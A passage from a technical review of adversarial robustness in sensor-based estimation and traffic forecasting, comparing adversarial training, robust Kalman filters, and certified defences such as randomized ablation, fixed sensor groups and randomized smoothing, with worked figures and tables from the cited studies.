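The first reductions in gain raise the nominal error only slightly. Lowering the gain from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the nominal error by 1.6% and cuts the worst-case error by 5%. Going from 0.70 to 0.61 raises the nominal error by 15% and cuts the worst-case error by only 2%. The same pattern is likely in other systems, because the Kalman filter minimizes the nominal error. A small change in L barely raises that error, while the worst-case error usually starts to fall immediately. A designer would therefore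 rarely want the filter with the lowest worst-case error.

A Kalman filter would also use a gain of 0.61 if the sensor's noise were 0.8 metres instead of 0.5. In this example, adversarial training has the same effect as pretending that the sensor is noisier than it is. Zhang and colleagues note a similar, older result by Doyle and Stein, which is that adding artificial noise can make a state estimator more robust.

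### Why poorly observed states suffer more

Observability, as defined earlier, is a yes-or-no property, so two systems can both be observable even if the readings of one depend only weakly on part of its state. The observability Gramian W measures how strong this dependence is. If the system starts at z and there is no noise, the sum of all the squared readings is zᵀWz. A small eigenvalue of W means that the initial state can move some distance in one direction with little effect on the readings.

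In Zhang and colleagues' example, the state is a pair of numbers that rotates a little at each step, and the only sensor measures the first number. The second number affects the readings only after the rotation has carried part of it into the first. For three rotation speeds, from fastest to slowest, they report the smallest eigenvalue of W as 1.22, 0.81 and 0.58. With six readings, the eigenvalues work out to 1.49, 0.66 and 0.34, so the reported figures appear to be their square roots.

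The square roots, 1.22, 0.81 and 0.58, are the total change in the readings when the state moves one unit in the least visible direction. An estimator that relied on the readings alone would have to multiply that change by 0.82, 1.23 or 1.72 to recover the full unit, and it would multiply a false change by the same factor. With the example's budget of ε = 0.5, an attacker could shift its estimate by 0.41, 0.62 or 0.86.

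A Kalman filter uses lower gains than this because it also uses prior knowledge, but the pattern is the same. As the rotation slowed, both risks rose and the two ends of the trade-off curve moved further apart. In a second system, the robust filter had a much lower worst-case error than the Kalman filter when observability was poor, and the advantage shrank as observability improved. Adversarial training therefore helps most where the state is hardest to observe. A designer who can add a sensor that measures the hidden quantity directly may not need adversarial training, since the new sensor would lower the required gain and reduce both errors.

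These bounds compare the attacked and nominal errors of one filter. A designer also needs to know how much less accurate the robust filter is when there is no attack. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on this loss, defined as the robust filter's total prediction-error variance minus the Kalman filter's.

### Whether a neural network escapes the trade-off

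Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network, with two layers of ten neurons, to estimate the initial state of a linear system. Its trade-off curves were roughly the same as the linear estimator's. In training and testing, they used 100 steps of gradient search to find attacks on the network. This search may miss the strongest attacks, so the network's true curves could be worse than the linear estimator's.

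The result is also weak evidence about learned estimators in general. The best linear estimator is already optimal for this system when there is no attack, which left little room for a network to improve on it. A network might improve more on linear estimators when an attack makes large changes to a few sensors, where even the median beats any linear rule.

Another test replaced the attack with drift in one sensor, a sine wave of amplitude 1 that repeated every ten steps. The robust filter, designed for an attack budget of ε = 0.75, was substantially more accurate than the Kalman filter, although the Kalman filter was better without the drift. The drift's total size over one cycle is about 2.2, three times the budget, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the attacks the filter was designed for. The robust filter also slightly outperformed a standard compromise between average-case and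 worst-case filtering, even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned that filter for the drift.

### A budget of energy is not a number of sensors

The ε in these results limits the total size of the changes over all readings, not the number of sensors the attacker controls. The experiments with a rotating state and with drift use a single sensor, read many times, so k = N = 1.

The difference matters when there are many sensors. Suppose an estimator averages N = 50 position sensors, and an attacker can change the readings by a total of ε = 5 metres, measured as a Euclidean norm. Spreading this evenly over k sensors changes each reading by ε/√k and moves the average by ε√k/N, which is 10 centimetres for one sensor, 32 for ten and 71 for all 50. The worst attack within the budget is a small change to every reading, so training prepares the estimator for that attack. The training gives no protection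 against one sensor that can report any value.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) shows that protection against small changes to all the readings conflicts with protection against outliers. The attacker sees all N readings and can change every one, as long as the root mean square change is at most η. The paper also covers other ways of averaging the changes. The adversarial influence function measures the largest shift in the estimate per unit of η, in the limit of very small η. The older influence function measures the shift per unit share of readings that become outliers.

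For Gaussian noise, their formulas give the following sensitivities. The cutoff estimators are Huber estimators, the compromise between average and median that Han and colleagues studied.

| Estimator | Sensitivity to small changes in all readings | Sensitivity to outliers, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Cutoff at 2σ | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| Cutoff at 1.345σ | 1.10 | 1.64 |
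| Cutoff at 0.5σ | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| Median of 50 readings | 5.00 | 1.25 |

No estimator of this kind can have a value below 1 in the first column, so the average is the least sensitive to an attacker with an energy budget.

The median does badly in the first column because an attacker can use the whole budget on the two middle readings. The figure of 5 applies only to tiny changes, but the median is still worse for larger ones. With σ = 1 metre and a root mean square change of 10 centimetres, the average moves by at most 10 centimetres, while the median can move by about 42 because the attacker needs to alter only the readings near the middle. If the limit of 10 centimetres applied to each reading separately, the median would also move by at most 10 centimetres. The choice of estimator can therefore depend on how the designer measures the budget, even when the limit is 10 centimetres in both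 cases.

Lai and Bayraktar then find the estimator that is least sensitive to small changes for a given limit on the influence of outliers. Like the cutoff estimators, it stops responding to a reading that moves further into the tails, but it does so gradually instead of at a sharp cutoff. They don't solve the case of an attacker limited only by the number of readings, where the optimisation problem is no longer convex.

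### Training traffic forecasters on a share of the sensors

Studies of traffic forecasting do report how many sensors are attacked. In their 2022 work on attacks, Liu and colleagues also trained Graph WaveNet on attacked readings, with 10% of the Bay Area's 325 road sensors altered. The mean absolute error under attack fell from about 6.15 to 2.46, while the error without an attack rose from 2.03 to 2.09, or 3%. Judged by average error, the training is worthwhile if the system is under attack more than about 2% of the time. But they tested it only against attacks on sensors chosen at random or by their place in the road network, and not against the gradient ranking that had done the most damage to the unprotected model.

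In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that attacking more sensors during training made the model less robust, contrary to their expectation. With 80% of the sensors attacked at each step, training was unstable and the model performed worse than one trained with 10%. They attributed this to overfitting.

Another possible reason is that the model learned to ignore most of the readings and predict typical traffic, much as Mo and Sinopoli's minimax estimator ignores its sensors once half are compromised. This may be the best response when 80% of the sensors are altered and each attacked reading can change by half of its full range, because little reliable information is left. But such a model would make poor use of unaltered readings when fewer sensors were under attack. If this explanation is right, setting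 k too high in training reduces accuracy for the same reason that trimming too many readings from an average does.

The choice of sensors mattered as well as their number. Training on a fixed set, such as the sensors with the most links, protected the model less than training on a new random set each time. But a changing set caused what Liu and colleagues call a forgetting issue, in which the model lost its resistance to sets it had met earlier. Their method, reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), has two additions:

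- A second network learns which sensors to attack. Its reward is the extra error that its choice causes compared with the choice of a simpler selection rule.
- The forecaster's output under attack must stay close to the unattacked forecast of its own previous version, as well as to the true speeds.

Training used attacks on 10% of the sensors, and testing used attacks on 20%. The table gives the mean absolute error for Graph WaveNet on Bay Area speeds and on a second Californian data set, PeMS-D4, which records traffic flow. The attack is the gradient-ranked one. TRADE is an existing method that balances error without an attack against error under attack.

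| Training | Speed, no attack | Speed, attacked | Flow, no attack | Flow, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 106.2 |
| Plain adversarial | 1.89 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| TRADE | 1.82 | 2.94 | 22.2 | 37.2 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 27.5 |

Every form of adversarial training removed most of the attack's effect. On the speed data, RDAT appears to do so with almost no increase in nominal error. On the flow data, it raised the nominal error by 9% and was not clearly better than plain adversarial training, which was 3% more accurate without an attack and 2% less accurate under one. These differences in nominal error are about as large as the variation between runs. The attacks also used the same five-step search as in 2022, which had failed to find the worst case for large budgets.

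The benefit of training with 10% of the sensors attacked carried over to tests in which more were attacked. RDAT had a lower error than the other forms of training when 40% to 100% of the sensors were attacked. With all of them attacked, its error was lower by 14% on the speed data and 3% on the flow data.

An average over all sensors can hide unequal losses in accuracy. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025) tests models that predict traffic accidents in New York and Chicago. Most entries in such data are zeros, so the study reports results for common and rare cases separately. It measures recall, the share of cases in a class that the model finds. When there was no attack, adversarial training with sensors chosen by their number of links reduced one model's recall on the New York data by 0.3 percentage points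 for the common class and 1.8 points for the rare one. Under attack, it raised recall for the rare class by 3.3 points, from 27.4% to 30.7%. A city that mainly wanted to find the rare cases would benefit only if attacks were under way more than about 36% of the time.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

The 2023 results measure the error over the whole road network, with the same kind of attack in training and testing. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) changes both. The simulated attacker wants to make one road look congested, so the error that matters is the one on that road. The attack targets a corridor of five connected sensors and also alters their immediate neighbours, so k is somewhat larger than five. It can change a reading by any amount, but a penalty on readings that disagree with nearby sensors or change abruptly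 makes the false data resemble a real traffic jam.

The table shows the error on the corridor for four of the 15 combinations of model and data. Speeds are in miles per hour and flows in vehicles per five minutes.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | RDAT | Trained on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area speed | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| STGCN, Bay Area speed | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 |
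| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 flow | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 flow | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |

RDAT's protection against this attack varied. It cut the error of STTN, an attention-based model, by about half on the Bay Area data and by 63% on the flow data, where it beat training on the attack itself. Zhang calls RDAT nearly useless against this attack, which is fair for Graph WaveNet. In five of the 15 cases, RDAT was worse than no protection.

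The protection from training on the attack also carried over only partly to a larger k. When the attacker altered sensors up to three links from the corridor instead of one, the error of the trained Graph WaveNet on Bay Area speeds rose from 14.4 to 18.8, and that of STGCN rose from 13.7 to 34.8. A model can evidently keep its protection at a larger k or lose most of it, and testing it only at the training value of k is not enough to tell which will happen.

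Any training is also limited by the fact that a well-made false traffic jam looks like a real one, so a forecaster that disregards false jams will miss some real ones. In one example, the attacker lowered the readings on a corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour. The unprotected model then forecast 31 miles per hour when the true speed was 68.1, and the model trained on this attack forecast 53.9.

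Zhang therefore adds a detector that compares each sensor with its neighbours and gives the forecaster a suspicion score as an extra input. With the detector, the forecast in the same example was 60.3. The detector reduced the error further in 13 of the 15 cases, and Zhang reports almost no loss of accuracy when there is no attack. But the detector is added to a model that has already been adversarially trained, so this probably doesn't include any accuracy lost in that training. With the detector, STGCN's error still rose from 12.6 to 32.8 as k increased, slightly more steeply than without it.

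Some of these attacked errors may also be well below the true worst case. When Zhang increased the search from 10 to 80 steps, the error with the detector rose from 5.1 to 23.8. The standard attack used 40 steps.

### Training against an attack limited by a detector

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) set the budget differently. Their attacker alters a single series of readings and stops just before a detector would raise an alarm. They trained a forecaster called Spacetime on clean data, then continued training it on attacked data. The table gives the mean absolute error before and after this second stage, in each data set's own units.

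| Data | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The usual trade-off appeared only on the traffic data, where the error was 6% higher without an attack and 5% lower under attack. Both errors fell on the other two datasets. On electricity data, Anand and Pappas saw a similar improvement without an attack, and they suggest that the second stage reduced overfitting.

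On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before the second stage and 2.75 after it. The error under attack still fell, but only because the model had become more accurate in general, so the drop doesn't mean the forecasters became more robust. Extra training on clean data might have produced the same drop, but the results include no such comparison.

The attack used in training was also far from the most damaging. Anand and Pappas tried a simpler attack that requires no access to the model and rescales the whole input as far as a second type of detector permits. With that detector in place, it raised the unprotected traffic forecaster's error to 0.261, compared with 0.069 for the gradient attack. They report this test only for the unprotected forecasters, so their results don't show whether the training would help against this attack.

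### Training against attacks and ordinary faults

A designer might accept a higher nominal error if adversarial training also helped with broken sensors, which are more common than attacks, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025), adversarial training made a traffic forecaster slightly more robust to Gaussian noise but did not clearly help when data were missing.

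*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests models that estimate one quantity from sensors that measure others, under simulated sensor failures of increasing severity. Without failures, an adversarially trained model estimated tyre temperature about as accurately as the ordinary model did, and it lost much less accuracy under most types of failure. For heart rate, the adversarially trained model also lost accuracy more slowly, but its error without failures was noticeably higher. Although its relative robustness score was the second best in the benchmark, its overall error score across the failures was worse than the ordinary model's.

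## Guarantees from estimates on subsets of sensors

The errors measured for adversarially trained models are not guarantees, because a better search might find a worse attack. A certificate is a proved bound on how far an output can move under any attack within a stated budget. A designer can obtain one for almost any learned estimator without analysing the model's internals:

1. Choose a subset size s.
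2. Train the model to estimate the unknown quantity from any s of the N sensors, by hiding the other readings at random.
3. In operation, run the model on many random subsets of s sensors.
4. Report the median of the outputs. A classifier reports the majority vote.

A compromised sensor can change only the outputs of subsets that contain it. The attacker may set that sensor's reading to any value, so the attack budget is just the number of compromised sensors, k.

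### The share of outputs an attacker can reach

Let C(N, s) be the number of ways to choose s sensors from N. Of these subsets, C(N − k, s) avoid all k compromised sensors, so the share that contains at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

The clean outputs are those the model would give without an attack. An attacker raises the median most by moving outputs from below it to above all the others. If the attacker moves a share Δ of the outputs this way, the median rises past a share Δ of the clean outputs, because half of the outputs must still lie below it. Lowering the median works the same way in reverse. The attacked median therefore lies between the 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ quantiles of the clean outputs, where a share q of the clean outputs lies below the q quantile. If Δ is one half or more, the attacker can move the median any distance.

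With 50 sensors and s = 5, there are 2,118,760 subsets. If k = 5, then 1,221,759 of them contain no compromised sensor, which gives Δ = 0.42. Δ rises to 0.49 at k = 6 and 0.55 at k = 7, where the guarantee no longer holds. With s = 1, Δ is k/50 and the guarantee holds up to k = 24, but each estimate uses only one sensor. Increasing s lets each estimate use more sensors but reduces the number of compromised sensors the guarantee can cover.

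The table gives approximate figures for the 50 position sensors, assuming Gaussian noise, a model that averages the s readings it receives, and a median taken over every subset.

| Subset size, s | Largest k covered | Increase in standard error over the plain average, no attack | Guaranteed limit on the shift, k = 3 | Guaranteed limit on the shift, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25% | 0.15σ | 2.05σ |
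| 2 | 14 | 2% | 0.21σ | 1.52σ |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 0.25σ | 1.48σ |
| 5 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.32σ | 0.95σ |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.75σ | 0.75σ |

Small subsets lose little accuracy here because the sensors are identical and the median pools information from all of them. Pairs look like the best choice unless the designer expects more than 14 compromised sensors. But a learned model often needs several readings at once. For example, if each sensor measures the distance to a different beacon, a single reading is not enough to determine a position, and taking the median of single-sensor estimates does not fix this.

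The interval can become useless well before it becomes infinite. With s = 5 and k = 6, it runs from the 1.3rd to the 98.7th percentile of the clean outputs. If 2% of the subsets produce estimates that are far too high, the upper end of the interval is one of those estimates, even though the median looks normal when there is no attack.

A defender under attack doesn't see the clean outputs either. The same argument works in reverse, so the clean median must lie between the 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ quantiles of the outputs the defender sees. But if Δ is above one quarter, the attacker can make this interval as wide as they like by pushing enough outputs to an extreme value. With s = 5, a defender can therefore compute a dependable interval during an attack only up to k = 2, although the median itself stays bounded up to k = 6. Both intervals limit only how far the attack moves the estimate, and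 any error in the clean median adds to that.

### Votes on partly hidden images

The formula for Δ comes from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which used it to protect image classifiers. Each pixel corresponds to a sensor. If a label wins a share p of the votes, an attacker can reduce that share by at most Δ, so the label keeps its majority if p − Δ exceeds one half. For 50 sensors with s = 5 and k = 5, that requires 92% of the votes.

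The idea of taking the median of numerical estimates is about as old. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019) suggests it as an extension of voting and notes that guarantees for such estimates require assumptions about how the uncorrupted ones are spread.

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation runs the classifier on 10,000 random subsets instead of all of them, so its guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The table shows how much accuracy the method lost on three standard image datasets when there was no attack.

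| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected | Altered pixels certified for at least half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The digits remain readable from 6% of their pixels, so the loss of accuracy is small. On the photographs, protecting less than 1% of the pixels lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

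The model's input also has to distinguish missing readings from real ones. Levine and Feizi encode each pixel as two numbers, its brightness v and 1 − v, and encode a hidden pixel as two zeros, which no real brightness can produce. A sensor system needs a similar marker so that a hidden speed reading is not confused with a speed of zero. Filling hidden pixels with the average brightness worked nearly as well on digits, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

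### Medians for continuous outputs

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies the median to software agents that act on messages from one another. The attacker can replace up to k of the N messages an agent receives. In one test, each of nine agents received eight messages and used subsets of two. With k = 2, Δ is 0.46, so the guarantee just holds.

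When attackers trained to do as much harm as possible falsified one or two messages, the protected agents performed about as well as they did without an attack. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applies, but the protected agents still performed better than the unprotected ones. Adversarial training helped no more than ordinary training, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's freedom to replace whole messages.

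When an output has several components, they take the median of each component separately and prove that it stays within the range of the clean outputs. They argue that a value in this range is usually safe. For example, if the clean subsets give speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, driving at 45 should be fine. But if half of the subsets give a left turn around an obstacle and half give a right turn, a value between them steers the vehicle into the obstacle.

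### Fixed groups of sensors

Another approach divides the sensors once into T separate groups and trains one model on each. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) does this for decision trees. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) extends the approach to any kind of model. Each compromised sensor affects at most one model's output, so k compromised sensors affect at most k/T of the outputs.

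For subsets of the same size, this guarantee is weaker. Random subsets of five sensors cover k = 6, but ten groups of five cover only k = 4, because the attacker can pick one sensor from each group. However, each model can specialise in its own sensors, and the guarantee is certain rather than probable. The guarantee also covers training data. An attacker who has controlled one sensor for years may have corrupted its reading in every training example, but this damages only the model that uses that sensor.

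The certificate for a particular estimate comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd's earlier paper, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022). The median is below an upper limit when most outputs are, so each output counts as a vote for "below" or "above". If 15 of 21 votes are "below", an attacker who controls four of those 15 models leaves 11 votes, still a majority, but one who controls five leaves only 10. The same count for a lower limit gives a second value of k, and the smaller of the two applies.

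Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on two tabular datasets. The Weather data have 128 input features, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature. The Ames data have 352 features of houses, and an estimated price counts as correct if it is within 15% of the true price. The table gives the percentage of estimates that are correct and guaranteed to stay correct when an attacker controls any k features.

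| Data and number of groups | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 5 groups | 85.3 | 77.4 | 62.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather, 11 groups | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.6 | 55.5 | 39.0 | 18.4 |
| Weather, 21 groups | 76.1 | 70.8 | 64.7 | 57.7 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| Ames, 5 groups | 84.6 | 72.0 | 39.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ames, 11 groups | 78.5 | 71.0 | 58.7 | 41.0 | 22.5 | 5.1 |
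| Ames, 21 groups | 65.5 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 50.2 | 41.6 | 32.4 |

When there is no attack, a single model with all the features is correct for 92.6% of the Weather cases and 88.1% of the Ames cases. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the extra kinds of robustness come "essentially for free", but their comparison is with randomized ablation, which already loses a lot of accuracy. Using 21 groups instead of the single model raises the share of temperature estimates that are off by more than 3 °C from 7% to 24%, but makes half of the estimates safe against any four corrupted features.

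Some of the guarantees in the table are very weak. Always guessing the median price from the training data would be correct for 31.4% of the houses under any attack. The certified percentage is only one point higher than that with 21 groups and k = 5, and it is well below 31.4% with 11 groups and k = 4.

Adding groups eventually reduces the protection as well as the accuracy. For the Weather data, the largest k certified for at least half of the estimates rises from two with five groups to four with 21, then falls to one with 51. With 51 groups, each model has only two or three features and is often wrong even without an attack. Splitting the features also prevents any model from learning a pattern that depends on two features in different groups.

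On the same data, an improved version of randomized ablation certified only one feature for half of the estimates, with accuracies of 75.2% and 67.2%. Part of the difference comes from the models, which were decision trees for the fixed groups and linear models for ablation. With linear models for both, the fixed groups still certified three features for Weather and two for Ames, at about the same accuracy as ablation. They were also much faster, needing 21 model runs to certify one estimate instead of 100,000.

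### Different kinds of sensors

Systems with several types of sensor can use a separate subset size for each type. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) develops this for pairs such as camera and depth images. An output is clean only if the subset contains no compromised inputs of either type, so the share of clean outputs is the product of the clean shares for the two types.

In one test, Wang and colleagues recognised emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each run used five video frames and 1,000 audio frames. With eight altered frames of each type, Δ is about 0.39, and their method certified more than 40% of the test cases. Randomized ablation, which drew 3,000 frames from both types together, certified none.

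This comparison makes ablation look worse than it is. Its Δ is about 0.46, so a label needs 96% of the votes to be certified. But the test used only 100 random subsets, and even if all 100 agree, we can conclude with the required 99.9% confidence only that the true vote share is at least about 93%. Ablation therefore could not have certified any case, however good the model was, though it might have certified some with more subsets.

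These certificates count pixels and frames, so they don't cover an attacker who controls a whole camera. If each whole sensor counts as one item, a car has few items, and some matter much more than others. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), a vehicle detector designed to cope with missing sensors scored 68.3 out of 100 with cameras and lidar, 63.6 without the cameras and 32.8 without the lidar. Suppose a car has six cameras and one lidar, and each estimate uses a random subset of three sensors. Only 43% of the subsets include the lidar, so most of the votes come from the much weaker camera-only estimates. Adding the lidar to every subset would fix this, but an attacker who controlled the lidar could then change every vote.

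### Subsets that do not determine the state

The earlier vehicle with three position sensors and ten speed sensors has enough redundancy to correct any one compromised sensor, but the median of estimates from random subsets of three sensors can lose that ability. Of the 286 possible subsets, 120 contain no position sensor, so a model using one of them can only estimate a typical position from its training data. If the vehicle is far ahead of that position and there is no attack, the median is still accurate because the other 166 subsets are the majority.

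If an attacker takes over one position sensor, they control the position that the model reports in the 45 subsets where it is the only position sensor, and can make it as low as the guess. With the 120 guesses, that makes 165 low outputs, more than half, so the median falls to the guess or below it. The certificate is still valid, because with Δ = 0.23 its interval extends down to the guesses, but it offers no useful protection.

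The designer can solve this by choosing the groups deliberately. With three groups and one position sensor in each, a single compromised sensor can spoil only one of the three estimates, and their median remains accurate. If the attacker can't reach one of the position sensors, the designer can also include that sensor in every group. The agents in Sun and colleagues' paper similarly always use their own observations, which are safe under the paper's threat model.

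### One flaw that reaches several sensors

When a flaw in one of five sensor models compromises ten of the 50 sensors, random subsets of five give no guarantee, because the share that include a compromised sensor, Δ, is 0.69, which is more than half. If the sensors are instead grouped by model, with one estimate per group, each flaw affects only one of the five estimates. The median therefore stays bounded even when two models are flawed and 20 sensors are compromised.

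This grouping protects against flaws shared by sensors of the same model, but it weakens protection against attacks on separate sensors. An attacker who compromises one sensor of each of three models controls three of the five estimates, which is enough to break the guarantee. The designer has to judge which kind of attack is more likely. No grouping helps if a single transmitter can reach all the sensors.

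### Readings taken over time

When the model uses only current readings, the attacker can switch to different sensors at every step without weakening the certificate. But many estimators use a history of readings, and a sensor compromised at any time within that history counts towards k. If a traffic forecaster uses 12 past readings per sensor, an attacker who moves to ten new sensors at every step can corrupt the histories of 120 sensors.

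Sun and colleagues point out that random sampling adds another problem, because a guarantee with 99.9% confidence at each step can fail at some point during a long journey. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 63%. Using every subset, or fixed groups, avoids this problem.

### Searching for a clean subset

The median needs most of the subsets to be clean, but a defender with a trusted reference needs only one clean subset. Several methods for vehicles that share perception data rely on this. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes ROBOSAC, which combines data from random subsets of other vehicles and compares each result with what the defending vehicle perceives by itself. A later method, *CP-uniGuard* (2025), doesn't require an advance estimate of how likely the other vehicles are to be malicious.

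A random subset is clean with probability 1 − Δ. With 50 sensors and subsets of five, a defender would need about two tries on average to find a clean one when k = 7, where the median's guarantee no longer holds, and about 40 when k = 25. Finding a clean subset is not a certificate, though, because a small false reading may pass the comparison, just as it may pass a threshold check.

### Certificates for small changes

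Much of the recent work on certificates for numerical estimates limits the size of the changes to the inputs instead of the number of sensors changed. The usual method, randomized smoothing, runs the model many times with Gaussian noise added to all the inputs and combines the outputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) average the outputs, and the latter notes that the original model needs no retraining. *FS-IQA* (2025), which protects models that score image quality, uses the median.

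If the added noise has standard deviation τ and the total change is limited to ε in the same way as for the adversarially robust Kalman filter, the attacked median stays between the Φ(−ε/τ) and Φ(ε/τ) quantiles of the clean outputs. For the average of 50 position sensors and ε = 5 metres, this bound allows a shift of up to 71 centimetres, which equals the worst possible shift calculated earlier. Like adversarial training with a limit on the total change, the certificate gives no protection against a single sensor that can report any value. Raising τ to cover larger changes makes the model's inputs noisier, which usually makes it less accurate when there is no attack.

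### How much the certificates understate

A certificate may be far below a system's real protection. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified half of the images against eight altered pixels, while the attack they tried needed 31 to change the classifier's answer or make it abstain for half of the images. The smallest number of pixels that would have this effect is somewhere between those two figures.

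*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) slightly improved Levine and Feizi's certificate and proved that no one can improve it further without assumptions about the model. For any larger attack, some model with the same vote shares would fail. A better guarantee therefore requires knowing how each model responds to false readings, instead of assuming that one false reading makes its output worthless.

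In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), using the robustness of the individual models gave much stronger certificates against label poisoning, an attack that changes the labels of training examples. A few large groups could then do better than many small ones. If the same holds for sensors, designers could keep more sensors in each group and lose less accuracy.

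Testing how closely these certificates match actual robustness is also difficult. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks designed for a single model were mostly ineffective against a system that splits its training data among many models. It does not present this as evidence of safety, because nobody has yet developed attacks aimed at both the grouping of the data and the vote among the models.
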